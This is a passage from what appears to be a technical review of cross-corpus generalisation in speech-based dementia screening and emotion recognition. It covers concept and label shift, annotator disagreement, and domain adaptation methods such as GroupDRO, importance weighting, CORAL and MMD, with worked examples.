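They ran leave-one-corpus-out tests and scored each model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person at risk gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUC, so in the loudness example it stays at 0.92 however far away callers hold their phones. A low AUC on a new corpus therefore means the model has a worse problem than a misplaced cut-off.

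Lu and colleagues examined 70 interpretable markers, such as pauses, speech rate and word choice. For each marker in each corpus, they divided the difference between the at-risk and healthy averages by the standard deviation. Of the 70 markers, 59 were higher for people at risk in at least one corpus and lower in at least one other. The share of silence, for instance, was lower for people at risk in NCMMSC but higher in the other three corpora.

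The 59 conflicts are about as many as chance would produce, because the rule counts any change of sign, however small. A marker unrelated to the disease would have a random sign in each corpus, and four random signs all agree with probability 2/16. If none of the 70 markers were related to the disease, about 61 of them (87.5%) would therefore conflict. The count shows that few markers have the same sign in every corpus, but not that the others truly reverse. The consistent markers include the proportions of pronouns and of function words, such as "the" and "of", which were higher among people at risk in all four corpora.

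The researchers then used XLM-R, a pretrained multilingual text model, to convert the transcripts into numerical representations, and tested a classifier on them. Its AUC averaged 0.769, but ranged from 0.968 on Chou to 0.520 on NCMMSC. The 95% confidence interval for NCMMSC, 0.407 to 0.627, includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing.

The mixture of tasks in NCMMSC is a more likely cause of that failure than the microphones or the language, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. The classifier's input was text, so the recording could affect it only through the transcripts. NCMMSC is in Mandarin, as were two of the three corpora used for training, and a classifier trained on Mandarin alone scored 0.739 on Pitt, the English corpus.

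Lu and colleagues also ran negative controls, which should score near 0.5 if the method is sound. Randomly shuffling the training labels gave 0.490, which is evidence against a leak from the test data. Metadata such as age and gender gave 0.469. The length of the recording or transcript gave 0.580, with an interval from 0.458 to 0.694, so it may carry some signal. A model that knew only which corpus each recording came from had to score exactly 0.500, because it gives everyone in the held-out corpus the same score.

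One possible remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which can hide a high loss on one corpus. GroupDRO treats each training corpus as a group g with average loss L_g and minimises the largest of these losses:

minimise over f: max_g L_g(f).

GroupDRO repeatedly multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η sets the step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one, so corpora on which the model does badly count for more. In the Alzheimer's experiment, GroupDRO averaged 0.766 and scored 0.504 on the worst corpus, both slightly below ordinary training.

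This may be because GroupDRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training corpora. For any nonnegative weights q_g that sum to one, Σ q_g L_g can't exceed the largest L_g, so a low worst-group loss guarantees a low loss on any such mixture. NCMMSC contains tasks that no mixture of the other three corpora would reproduce. The comparison also tested only one configuration of GroupDRO, with a simple classifier on fixed text representations.

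The researchers' own remedy combines the text model with a few markers. For each test, they chose the four markers that worked best on the training corpora, fitted a small classifier to them and averaged its score with the text model's:

score = α × marker score + (1 − α) × text score.

The mean AUC was highest, at 0.785, with α = 0.5, but the AUC on the worst corpus was highest with α = 0.75, where it rose from 0.520 to 0.615. The 95% interval for that gain runs from −0.004 to 0.195, so the improvement may be large or absent. Choosing markers on the training corpora can't guard against reversals in the target corpus. The four markers chosen for NCMMSC included speech rate, which Lu and colleagues had found to be inconsistent.

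### Does a model use what a probe can find?

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property from a set of features or from a model's representation. Lu and colleagues trained one, in effect a domain classifier, to identify the corpus from the markers, and it scored 0.899. This result is not evidence that the screening models failed because they relied on corpus identity, since the probe used the markers and the text model used transcripts. Corpus identity would also have been nearly useless for predicting the diagnosis. Between 54% and 63% of the recordings in each corpus come from people at risk, so the best guess is "at risk" in every corpus.

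Even a probe applied to the model itself shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, almost the same as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with.

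To show that a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change only that feature in the input and see whether the predictions change. The telephone company could pass its complaints calls through the sales codec. If the model then labels the same angry callers calm, it relies on the codec. A researcher can also remove information about a property from the model's internal representation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021, by repeatedly finding the directions from which a linear classifier could read a property and projecting them out. How well a probe had recovered a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt the model. Such a test also needs a control that removes the same number of random directions, because any removal may do some damage.

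Liu and colleagues came close to testing whether a model uses differences between recordings in the Pitt corpus. They trained a model only on the participants' speech, then tested it on the interviewers' voices from the sessions. The model predicted the participant's diagnosis from the interviewer's voice with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% on the Mandarin corpus. Interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia, but this result and the results on silence together make it likely that the model had learned something about the recordings.

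Wilf and Provost (2020), in *Dynamic Layer Customization for Noise Robust Speech Emotion Recognition*, show that such dependence can hurt performance when the noise is unfamiliar. They added three types of noise to IEMOCAP and built a model that sent each clip to a part of the network specialised in its type of noise. When the test contained only familiar noise, this model's unweighted average recall (UAR) was 2 to 3 points higher than that of a model that treated all clips alike. When one type of noise was missing from training, its UAR was 4 to 6 points lower.

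## What happens when two datasets label emotion differently?

Two datasets could contain the same recordings and still train a model to give different answers, because their creators defined or collected the labels differently. This problem is called concept shift, and using cleaner audio doesn't remove it.

### What a label records

In many acted corpora, the label is the emotion that researchers asked the actor to express. In MSP-Podcast, it is the judgement of several listeners. The intended emotion and the listeners' judgement can differ considerably, as they did in the Danish corpus DES. For CREMA-D, researchers asked people to judge each clip from the voice alone, the face alone or both. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) notes that many speech studies use the labels from voice and face together, or don't specify which labels they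 use. A model that receives only the voice may then have to predict a judgement that depended on the face.

*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares ratings of the same parliamentary speeches from video and from transcripts. Ratings of how positive a speech was correlated at 0.71 between the two formats, but ratings of arousal correlated at only 0.12, so a speech's arousal rating from the transcript was a poor predictor of its rating from video.

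The same emotion label can also cover different behaviour in acted and spontaneous speech. When Deschamps-Berger and colleagues trained a model on acted speech from IEMOCAP and tested it on real emergency calls, it distinguished anger from neutral speech with an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 61.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The language and the task changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of acting.

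The options raters are given also affect their answers. MSP-IMPROV's raters chose between anger, happiness, sadness, neutral and "other", while MSP-Podcast's had nine options, including contempt and disgust. A rater who hears contempt can report it in MSP-Podcast but has to choose a different label in MSP-IMPROV.

Raters disagree more in some corpora than in others. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 for IEMOCAP and 0.23 for MSP-Podcast, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Individual raters can also differ widely. In Chou's figures for IEMOCAP, among four emotions, one rater chose "neutral" in 8% of ratings and another in 53%, with about 6,000 clips each. They may not have rated the same clips, which could explain part of the gap. A model that Chou trained on the first rater's labels recognised 8% of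 neutral test clips, and one trained on the second rater's labels recognised 81%.

Numerical ratings raise similar problems. IEMOCAP uses a scale from 1 to 5 and MSP-Podcast uses one from 1 to 7, according to *MSF-SER* (2025). The formula x′ = 1 + 1.5(x − 1) converts the first scale to the second, but the converted ratings are comparable only if raters used both scales in the same way. *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (Lahtinen, Vaaras and colleagues, 2025) found differences even among five Finnish listeners who used identical sliders. Rescaling each listener's ratings to a common mean and standard deviation significantly improved agreement. However, rescaling can also erase a real difference, for instance if one listener happened to receive angrier clips.

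MSP-IMPROV's arousal scale runs backwards, from 1 for active to 5 for calm. Lin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Emotion as a Distribution*, confirmed this from the corpus's average ratings, which are 2.76 for angry clips and 3.86 for neutral ones. If higher numbers meant more arousal, angry speech would be calmer than neutral speech. A developer who notices the reversal can correct it by subtracting every rating from 6.

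### One clip, five votes and two labels

Suppose five listeners hear the same customer. Two choose "neutral", one "anger", one "frustration" and one "annoyance". The label depends on how the researchers count these votes:

| Rule | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| Most votes, with all emotions separate | Neutral |
| More than half the votes, with all emotions separate | None, so the clip is left out |
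| Most votes, after merging frustration and annoyance into anger | Angry |
| Keep every vote | 40% neutral, 20% each for the other three |

If corpus A uses the first rule and corpus B the third, the clip is neutral in A and angry in B. A classifier that receives only the clip gives one answer, so it must be wrong in one of them. More generally, if a share d of the clips get different labels under the two rules, the classifier's error rates on those clips and the rest together satisfy

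error on A + error on B ≥ d.

With d = 20%, its average accuracy over the two corpora can't exceed 90%, however much training data it has.

Aligning the acoustic features of the two corpora can't fix this. Alignment methods change a model's representation until the source and target have similar distributions, but the corpora in this example contain identical recordings, so their features already match and the labels still disagree. However the representation changes, the model gives the same clip the same prediction, so it can't match both labels. A developer can't infer the counting rule from the target's unlabelled recordings either, and needs labelled target examples or a description of the rule. The developer can then give each corpus its own output layer.

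### Mapping labels to a shared list

When labels differ, researchers usually map each corpus to a few emotions that all the corpora share, as Ma and colleagues did with four. This discards fear, which is common in emergency calls. Researchers who reduce IEMOCAP to four classes often merge excitement into happiness, so "happy" covers a wider range of speech there than in a corpus without the merger.

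Two datasets can also use the same emotion label to mean different things. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, tested this on written English, using Reddit comments (the GoEmotions dataset), film subtitles (XED) and social media posts (BRIGHTER). They trained one network with a separate output layer for each dataset, so they could compare all three outputs on the same texts. On 2,765 BRIGHTER texts, the BRIGHTER output classified 70.8% as fearful and the GoEmotions output 7.6%. Yet both ranked the texts similarly from least to most fearful (rank correlation 0.90).

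The outputs therefore disagreed mainly about where to draw the line. Under pure label shift, the probabilities p_A and p_B that the two outputs predict for a text have log-odds that differ by a constant b:

log(p_B / (1 − p_B)) = log(p_A / (1 − p_A)) + b.

Öhman and Koufakou calculated the shift b from how often the label appears in each training set. Across 30 comparisons covering five emotions, applying this shift halved the average gap between the outputs' probabilities, from 0.193 to 0.096. But it can't change the order in which an output ranks texts, and for surprise, the XED and BRIGHTER outputs ranked the BRIGHTER texts very differently, with a correlation of 0.33.

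They also trained separate models on each dataset and tested them on the other two. Compared with models trained on the target dataset, these models lost 55% of the ability to separate texts with an emotion from texts without it. That figure overstates the effect of the labels, because subtitles and Reddit comments also differ as texts. Good agreement between outputs didn't prevent large losses. In 15 of the 23 comparisons with a rank correlation of at least 0.70, the transferred model still lost at least half of this ability.

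### Keeping the full spread of votes

Counting rules also determine which clips a corpus leaves out. In Chou's figures, requiring a label to win a majority of votes removes 45% of MSP-Podcast and 31% of IEMOCAP, while requiring only more votes than any other label removes 20% and 25%. Many of the missing clips are ambiguous, but a telephone service has to process ambiguous speech too.

Soft labels keep these clips by making the vote shares the training target. If q_k is the share of votes for emotion k and p_k the model's predicted probability, training minimises

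−Σ q_k log p_k,

which is lowest when the predictions equal the vote shares.

Chou compared training sets built under three rules: majority, most votes (plurality) and an "all-inclusive" rule that keeps every clip. The models used a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network. After training on eight emotions in MSP-Podcast, they had to recognise four in MSP-IMPROV. The scores are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the emotions:

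| Rule for training clips | Test clips with a majority | Test clips with a plurality | All test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.445 | 0.441 | 0.520 |
| Plurality | 0.445 | 0.448 | 0.521 |
| All-inclusive | 0.458 | 0.459 | 0.523 |

The all-inclusive rule did best in every column, but by at most 1.8 points. It also provided almost twice as many training clips as the majority rule, so the gain may come from the amount of data rather than from the ambiguous votes. A clip in the last column can have more than one correct emotion, so the higher scores there don't mean that ambiguous clips are easier.

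Soft labels have their own problems. Five votes give only a rough estimate of the spread of opinion. If 30% of all listeners would hear anger in a clip, the share among five of them has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 5), or about 20 percentage points. Vote shares also depend on the options that raters had, so nobody can tell from votes on four emotions how the same people would have voted on nine.

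### Modelling the annotators

Another approach is to predict each annotator's ratings instead of the average. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, assumed that people who rate a new corpus resemble some of those who rated an old one. They trained a network on features of the audio and the words, with a separate output for each of the 1,998 MSP-Podcast annotators who had enough ratings. For each annotator in a new corpus, they found the output that best matched some of that person's ratings. They then used that output, without further training, to predict the person's ratings of other clips.

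They scored predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which penalises differences in scale as well as in ranking. For predictions with mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p, ratings with mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t, and a correlation ρ between them,

CCC = 2ρσ_pσ_t / (σ_p² + σ_t² + (μ_p − μ_t)²).

Perfectly correlated predictions with the right spread, but one standard deviation too high, score 2/3 instead of 1.

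The table shows how well four models predicted the average rating of each clip in three target corpora. The third corpus, MuSE, contains monologues by 28 students. The first model was trained to predict average ratings on MSP-Podcast, without any target labels. The last two are the first model fine-tuned on target labels, either for one pass through the data or until it stopped improving.

| Target | No target labels | Matched annotators | One pass of fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
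|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.629 | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.695 |
| MSP-IMPROV, arousal | 0.479 | 0.610 | 0.549 | 0.586 |
| MuSE, arousal | 0.619 | 0.719 | 0.627 | 0.637 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.505 | 0.516 | 0.584 | 0.678 |
| MSP-IMPROV, valence | 0.466 | 0.538 | 0.548 | 0.597 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.544 | 0.625 | 0.638 | 0.655 |

Matching scored higher than the model without target labels in every row, though only slightly for arousal on IEMOCAP. Matching uses target labels, so one pass of fine-tuning is the fairer comparison. Matching did clearly better than fine-tuning for arousal on MSP-IMPROV and MuSE, but fine-tuning scored higher in the other four rows.

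About 15 to 20 ratings per annotator were enough to find a good match. For IEMOCAP, where four annotators qualified, that is only about 60 to 80 ratings in total. MSP-IMPROV had about 513 annotators, so even 15 ratings each would total about 7,700.

The method also relies on knowing who rated each clip. Within MSP-Podcast, averaging the outputs for a clip's actual raters gave a CCC of 0.658 for arousal. Averaging all 1,998 outputs gave 0.588, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.599. The telephone company's new calls have no raters, so the company would first have to decide whose judgement the system should imitate.

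### Does arousal transfer better than valence?

Predicting arousal and valence avoids incompatible lists of emotions, and several results suggest that arousal predictions transfer to a new speech corpus better than valence predictions. On MSP-Podcast, Tavernor and Mower Provost's ordinary model predicted arousal and valence about equally well, with CCCs of 0.599 and 0.587. On all three new corpora, it scored higher for arousal than for valence (see the first column of the table). Lin and colleagues trained a model of speech and text on IEMOCAP, where it scored 0.66 on both. On MSP-IMPROV, after they reversed the arousal scale, it scored 0.35 for arousal and 0.29 for valence. That comparison may understate how well valence predictions transfer, because many MSP-IMPROV clips repeat fixed sentences whose words don't reveal the emotion.

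A likely reason is that listeners judge arousal mostly from the sound of a voice and valence partly from the words. *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen, 2026) reports that predictions from audio reached a CCC of 0.69 for arousal but only 0.21 for valence. Predictions from transcripts reached 0.20 for arousal and 0.27 for valence. Features from a speech emotion model trained without any Finnish gave 0.65 for arousal on their own, after the researchers trained a small network to convert them into Finnish ratings. Loudness and pitch can signal arousal in many languages, but the words that signal valence change with language and topic. Similarly, *Going Retro* (2023) found that changes in pitch, timing and other vocal features of synthetic speech conveyed the intended arousal well but the intended valence only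 partly.

Some measurements don't show an advantage for arousal over valence. When Tavernor and Mower Provost's ordinary model predicted individual annotators' ratings on MuSE, it scored 0.26 for arousal and 0.39 for valence. Outside speech, arousal often looks less stable than valence. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), the models' agreement with human arousal ratings averaged 0.22 on synthetic portraits and 0.89 on another set of faces. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that language models' internal emotion patterns generally correlated less strongly with arousal than with valence. The correlation with arousal more than doubled when the researchers used stories written by a different model. The advantage of arousal therefore seems to depend on both the raters and the model having access to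 the voice.

Dimensional targets also discard information. Lin and colleagues' shared scheme keeps valence and arousal but drops dominance, a dimension that helps separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and highly activated. For corpora with only category labels, *Learning Arousal-Valence Representation from Categorical Emotion Labels of Speech* (2023) presents a model that learns to predict valence and arousal from those labels. This conversion can't recover distinctions the original raters made but couldn't record, such as how angry an "angry" clip sounded.

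### Appraisal dimensions across age groups

Some psychologists describe emotions by how people evaluate their situation, such as whether they expected it, whether it serves their goals and whether they can cope with it. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, tested whether these evaluations, called appraisals, transfer better than emotion names. They recorded 52 young adults doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant controlled by a hidden person, and compared them with older adults from an earlier corpus that used the same protocol.

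Six annotators rated the new clips on novelty, pleasantness, goal conduciveness, coping and arousal, and on the intensity of named emotions. The comparison used five named emotions: relaxed, interested, frustrated, annoyed and surprised. The researchers trained models on combined audio, video and text from one age group and used them to predict ratings for the same group or the other. They treated correlations below 0.1 as practically zero and weighed the evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another.

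For models trained on older adults and tested on young ones, the evidence favoured the hypothesis that predictions of named emotions were practically useless by a factor of 19. In the other direction, it weakly favoured useful predictions, by a factor of 2. For appraisals summarised over a whole clip, the evidence favoured useful predictions in both directions, by factors of 57 and 14.

Appraisals and named emotions lost a similar amount when the age group changed. Fournier and colleagues tested whether the losses differed, and the evidence favoured no difference by a factor of more than 1,000. Appraisals scored higher in every condition. Within the young adult group, they averaged 0.37, compared with 0.25 for named emotions. A similar loss therefore brought named emotions close to zero but left appraisals higher. Annotators also tended to agree more on appraisals, which makes them easier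 to predict in any corpus. Arousal was an exception to the strong results, scoring 0.21 on young adults compared with 0.48 for pleasantness.

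## When can unlabelled data from the new source help?

Several methods use only unlabelled calls to adapt a model to the telephone company's callers. Each depends on an assumption about how the calls differ from the training corpus.

### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new domain, for tasks with two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers the developer is choosing from, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the probabilities that classifier h is wrong on the source and on the target. Then for every h in H,

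ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*.

The source error ε_S(h) is easy to estimate from held-out source clips. The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently classifiers in H can behave in the two domains. For any two classifiers h and h′, take the share of clips on which they disagree and compare that share between source and target:

d(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|,

where the maximum is over all pairs in H. The divergence runs from 0 to 2, and estimating it takes no labels, because it compares predictions only with each other. The last term is the joint error of the best single classifier for both domains:

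λ* = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

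The loudness example shows the size of each term. The model labels a clip angry if it is louder than −25 dB, and H contains every rule of this kind with a different cut-off. The model's error is 0.16 on the training corpus and 0.30 on callers who hold the phone twice as far away. The best single cut-off for both is −28 dB, with an error of 0.20 on each, so λ* is 0.40. The two corpora differ most in the share of clips quieter than −28 dB, which is 35.5% in the training corpus and 64.5% on the phone line, so ½d is 0.29. The bound is therefore

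0.16 + 0.29 + 0.40 = 0.85.

This bound is correct but useless, since tossing a coin has an error of 0.50. If the company subtracts each corpus's average loudness, the divergence falls to zero and λ* falls to 0.32. The bound then drops to 0.48 and the true error to 0.16.

Nobody can compute λ* without target labels, because it includes the target error of h*. Ben-David and colleagues note that a developer with enough labelled target data to estimate λ* accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they assumed λ* was negligible. This assumption is reasonable for reviews, since words of praise mean much the same for books and for kitchenware. It is much less safe for two emotion corpora whose listeners had different criteria for anger.

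### Measuring divergence with a domain classifier

Finding the pair of classifiers that maximises the divergence is usually too hard to compute. Ben-David and colleagues instead trained a domain classifier to tell source examples from target examples. With equal numbers of each and an error rate e, the estimated distance is

2(1 − 2e).

If the domain classifier does no better than guessing, e = 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it is wrong one time in ten, the distance is 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6. In the loudness example, the best single cut-off for telling the phone line from the studio has an error of 35.5%, which gives a distance of 0.58, twice the 0.29 above.

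With a distance of 1.6, the middle term of the bound is 0.8. Even if a model made no mistakes on the source and λ* were zero, the bound would guarantee only that its error on the target is at most 80%. More generally, half the distance is 1 − 2e, so the bound is at least 50%, no better than a coin toss, once the domain classifier is right three times in four. Domain classifiers often exceed that accuracy on corpora recorded with different equipment.

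The bound is loose partly because it allows for the worst case. A faint hum on every phone call makes the domains easy to separate, and that separation counts fully toward the bound even if the hum doesn't affect the emotion model's predictions. The proxy distance isn't a safe substitute for the divergence, because the proxy can only underestimate it.

Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term. With m unlabelled examples from each domain, this term is

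4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The review classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. With m = 5,000 the term comes to about 9.7, for an error rate that can't exceed 1.

The distance is still useful for comparing sources. In the review experiments, Ben-David and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing reviews. A company choosing between training corpora could rank them by distance, although the ranking would leave out λ*.

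### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the source has the right labels for each kind of clip but the wrong proportions of each kind. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each source clip the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

where p_S and p_T are the probability densities of the inputs in source and target. The weighted average loss on the source then equals the average loss on the target, and the developer trains the model to minimise it.

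Suppose 90% of the clips in a training corpus come from people under 40, compared with half of the company's calls, and that a model is wrong on 10% of younger voices and 30% of older ones. Its error on the corpus is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 12%. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for younger speakers and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for older ones, and the weighted error is

0.9 × 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.20,

which is the model's true error on the calls. The correction has a price, because a few clips now count for a great deal. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 1,000 clips with these weights it is 360.

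If the corpus had no speakers over 40, p_S(x) would be zero for half of the calls, and no weighting of the existing clips could make up for the missing ones. RAVDESS, whose oldest actor was 33, has this problem for a service with elderly callers. *KMM-CP* (2026) studies the more common case, in which the source covers part of the target's range only thinly. The weights in that part become very large, and the effective sample size falls sharply.

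Developers only need the ratio of the two densities, which are unknown and impractical to estimate from hundreds of features. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) points out that any domain classifier that outputs probabilities also estimates this ratio. With equal numbers of clips from each corpus, a clip given a 90% probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The method breaks down if the classifier can separate the two corpora perfectly, because every source clip then gets a weight close to zero.

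Hassan, Damper and Niranjin (2012), in *On Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, tested importance weighting on three acted corpora: DES (Danish), EMO-DB (German) and a Serbian corpus. They trained on two and tested on the third, using four emotions. Three of their methods estimate the weights directly. Kernel mean matching (KMM) makes the weighted source and the target agree on the averages of many functions of the features, KLIEP minimises a measure of the information lost by using the weighted source in place of the target, and uLSIF fits the ratio by least squares. They also tested a normalisation method from speech recognition. The table gives UAR in per cent, with 25% expected from guessing:

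| Method | DES | EMO-DB | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.5 | 39.5 | 63.3 |
| Normalisation | 41.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
| KMM | 42.8 | 43.6 | 65.5 |
| KLIEP | 43.3 | 41.3 | 65.2 |
| uLSIF | 44.7 | 46.1 | 64.5 |
| No correction, trained on other speakers of the same corpus | 76.0 | 84.8 | 81.2 |

Every correction helped on every corpus, but none came close to the result in the last row of the table. With uLSIF, the share of the achievable improvement over guessing rose from 30% to 39% on DES, from 24% to 35% on EMO-DB and from 68% to 70% on the Serbian corpus. The raw gain on DES was 4.2 points, or about nine of the 208 test clips. The largest gain came on a simpler task, telling high from low arousal on DES, where uLSIF raised UAR from 71.4% to 82.4%. For valence on the same corpus, it scored 51.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

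Hassan and colleagues also used a statistical test to check each of 6,552 features for a shift between the training and test clips. When the clips came from the same speakers, about 5% of the features differed significantly, roughly what chance would produce at the usual threshold. With new speakers from the same corpus, between 35% and 77% did. They took this as evidence of covariate shift, but the test only detects a change in P(x), which label shift and concept shift can also cause.

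### Correcting for label shift

If only the proportions of the emotions have changed, the developer can recover the new proportions from the model's own mistakes. Let C be a confusion matrix in which C_ij is the share of clips of class j that the model labels as class i, measured on held-out source clips. Let q_i be the share of target clips that the model labels i, and π_j the unknown share of class j in the target. As long as each emotion sounds the same in both places,

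q = Cπ, and therefore π = C⁻¹q.

The loud-or-quiet rule flags 80% of angry clips and 20% of calm ones as angry. On the telephone line it flags 26% of calls. If π is the share of callers who are angry, then 0.26 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π), which gives π = 0.06/0.6 = 10%, the true figure. The developer then multiplies the model's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's share in the new data to its share in the training data, and rescales the results to sum to one. The probability that a loud caller is angry falls from 0.80 to 0.31.

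Predicting "calm" for every caller is now the most accurate choice, but it is useless to the company. The company should instead consider both the corrected probabilities and how bad each mistake is. If missing an angry caller is five times as bad as a false alarm, the service should transfer any call where the probability of anger exceeds 1/6, which includes the loud calls.

The correction goes badly wrong if the sound of an emotion has changed too. Take the model with the −25 dB cut-off, which recognises 84.1% of angry clips in the training corpus and flags 15.9% of calm ones. When callers hold the phone twice as far away and half of them are angry, it flags only 21.7% of all calls. The formula then gives

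π = (0.217 − 0.159) / (0.841 − 0.159) = 0.085,

so the company would conclude that about 9% of its callers are angry when the true share is 50%. A weak classifier causes a different problem. If it flags 55% of angry clips and 45% of calm ones, the formula divides by 0.10, and any error in the measured share of flagged calls grows tenfold.

### Normalisation

Corpus normalisation works like speaker normalisation, but uses each feature's mean and standard deviation over the whole corpus. It assumes that the corpora differ only in the position and scale of each feature and contain the same mix of emotions.

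Normalisation can be harmful when the mix of calm and angry callers changes. Suppose the company's callers hold the phone normally, so that calm calls average −30 dB and angry ones −20 dB, as in the training corpus, but only a tenth of the callers are angry. The recordings need no correction, but the average call is −29 dB, compared with −25 dB in the balanced corpus. Subtracting each dataset's average from its calls puts the cut-off at 0 dB and the company's average calm call at −1 dB. The model then flags 42% of calm callers instead of 16%, and its UAR falls from 84% to 77%.

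Kaya and Karpov, in *Efficient and effective strategies for cross-corpus acoustic emotion recognition*, start from speaker normalisation, the option that worked best for Schuller and colleagues. They also rescale each value non-linearly and rescale each clip's list of features as a whole.

Rescaling the inputs cannot correct for a difference in how sound relates to the label. In *LSTM based Cross-corpus and Cross-task Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, Kaya, Fedotov and colleagues (2018) normalised each speaker's data in three corpora, then trained a recurrent network on one corpus and tested it on another. For arousal, predictions correlated positively with the ratings in all six tests, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.51. For valence, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.24 in the two tests between the French corpus RECOLA and the English corpus SEMAINE, but ranged from −0.06 to −0.15 in the four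 tests that involved the third corpus, CreativeIT.

A likely reason is that more activated speech tended to be more pleasant in RECOLA and SEMAINE but less pleasant in CreativeIT. A network that has learned to treat activated speech as pleasant will tend to predict pleasantness in the wrong direction on CreativeIT, even if the features match closely across datasets. Detecting this reversal requires CreativeIT's labels.

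### Correlation alignment

Normalisation treats each feature separately. Correlation alignment, or CORAL, also matches how features vary together. Pitch and loudness might rise together in one corpus and vary almost independently in another. Let Σ_S and Σ_T be the covariance matrices of source and target, which contain the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. After centring both corpora at zero, CORAL transforms each source clip into

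x′ = Σ_T^(1/2) Σ_S^(−1/2) x.

Multiplying by Σ_S^(−1/2) removes the source's correlations, and multiplying by Σ_T^(1/2) introduces the target's. The developer then trains the classifier on the transformed clips with their original labels. With one feature, CORAL is equivalent to normalising each corpus. To apply the same idea to a neural network, the developer can add the squared difference between the source and target covariance matrices of the network's representation to the training loss.

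CORAL assumes that the corpora differ by a linear transformation that doesn't change the meaning of each clip. It therefore has the same problems as normalisation when the mix of emotions changes or a relationship reverses. It also doesn't account for differences that means and covariances don't capture. For example, a corpus with two tight clusters of clips, one calm and one angry, can have the same mean and covariance as a corpus with a single broad cluster. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) attributes this weakness to all methods that match chosen statistics.

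Estimating the matrices also takes a lot of data. The 1,406 features that Schuller and colleagues used have 989,121 distinct variances and covariances, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred clips. Developers usually reduce the number of features first or add a small constant to each variance.

Speaker recognition systems regularly use CORAL. Li, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *The CORAL++ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Speaker Recognition*, refined it and cut the error rate by 9.4% relative to ordinary CORAL. Alignment is easier for speaker recognition than for emotion recognition, though, because a speaker's identity is a fact, while emotion labels depend on listeners' judgement.

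### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions rather than a few statistics. It is the largest difference between source and target in the average value of any function from a large family of smooth functions. A kernel k(x, z), which measures the similarity of two clips, defines the family and makes the calculation simple:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(x, z),

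where x and x′ are source clips and z and z′ are target clips. MMD is small when source clips are as similar to target clips as they are to each other.

Suppose two source clips have feature values 0 and 2, and two target clips both have the value 1. Both means are 1, so comparing them would reveal no difference. With the common kernel k(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)²/2), the average over all pairs, including each clip paired with itself, is 0.568 within the source and 1 within the target. The average between source and target is 0.607. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is therefore 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.35, so MMD detects the difference in spread. With this kernel, the MMD between two full distributions is zero only if they are identical.

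KMM uses MMD to choose weights for the source clips. Neural networks use it in training, where they minimise

source classification loss + γ × MMD²,

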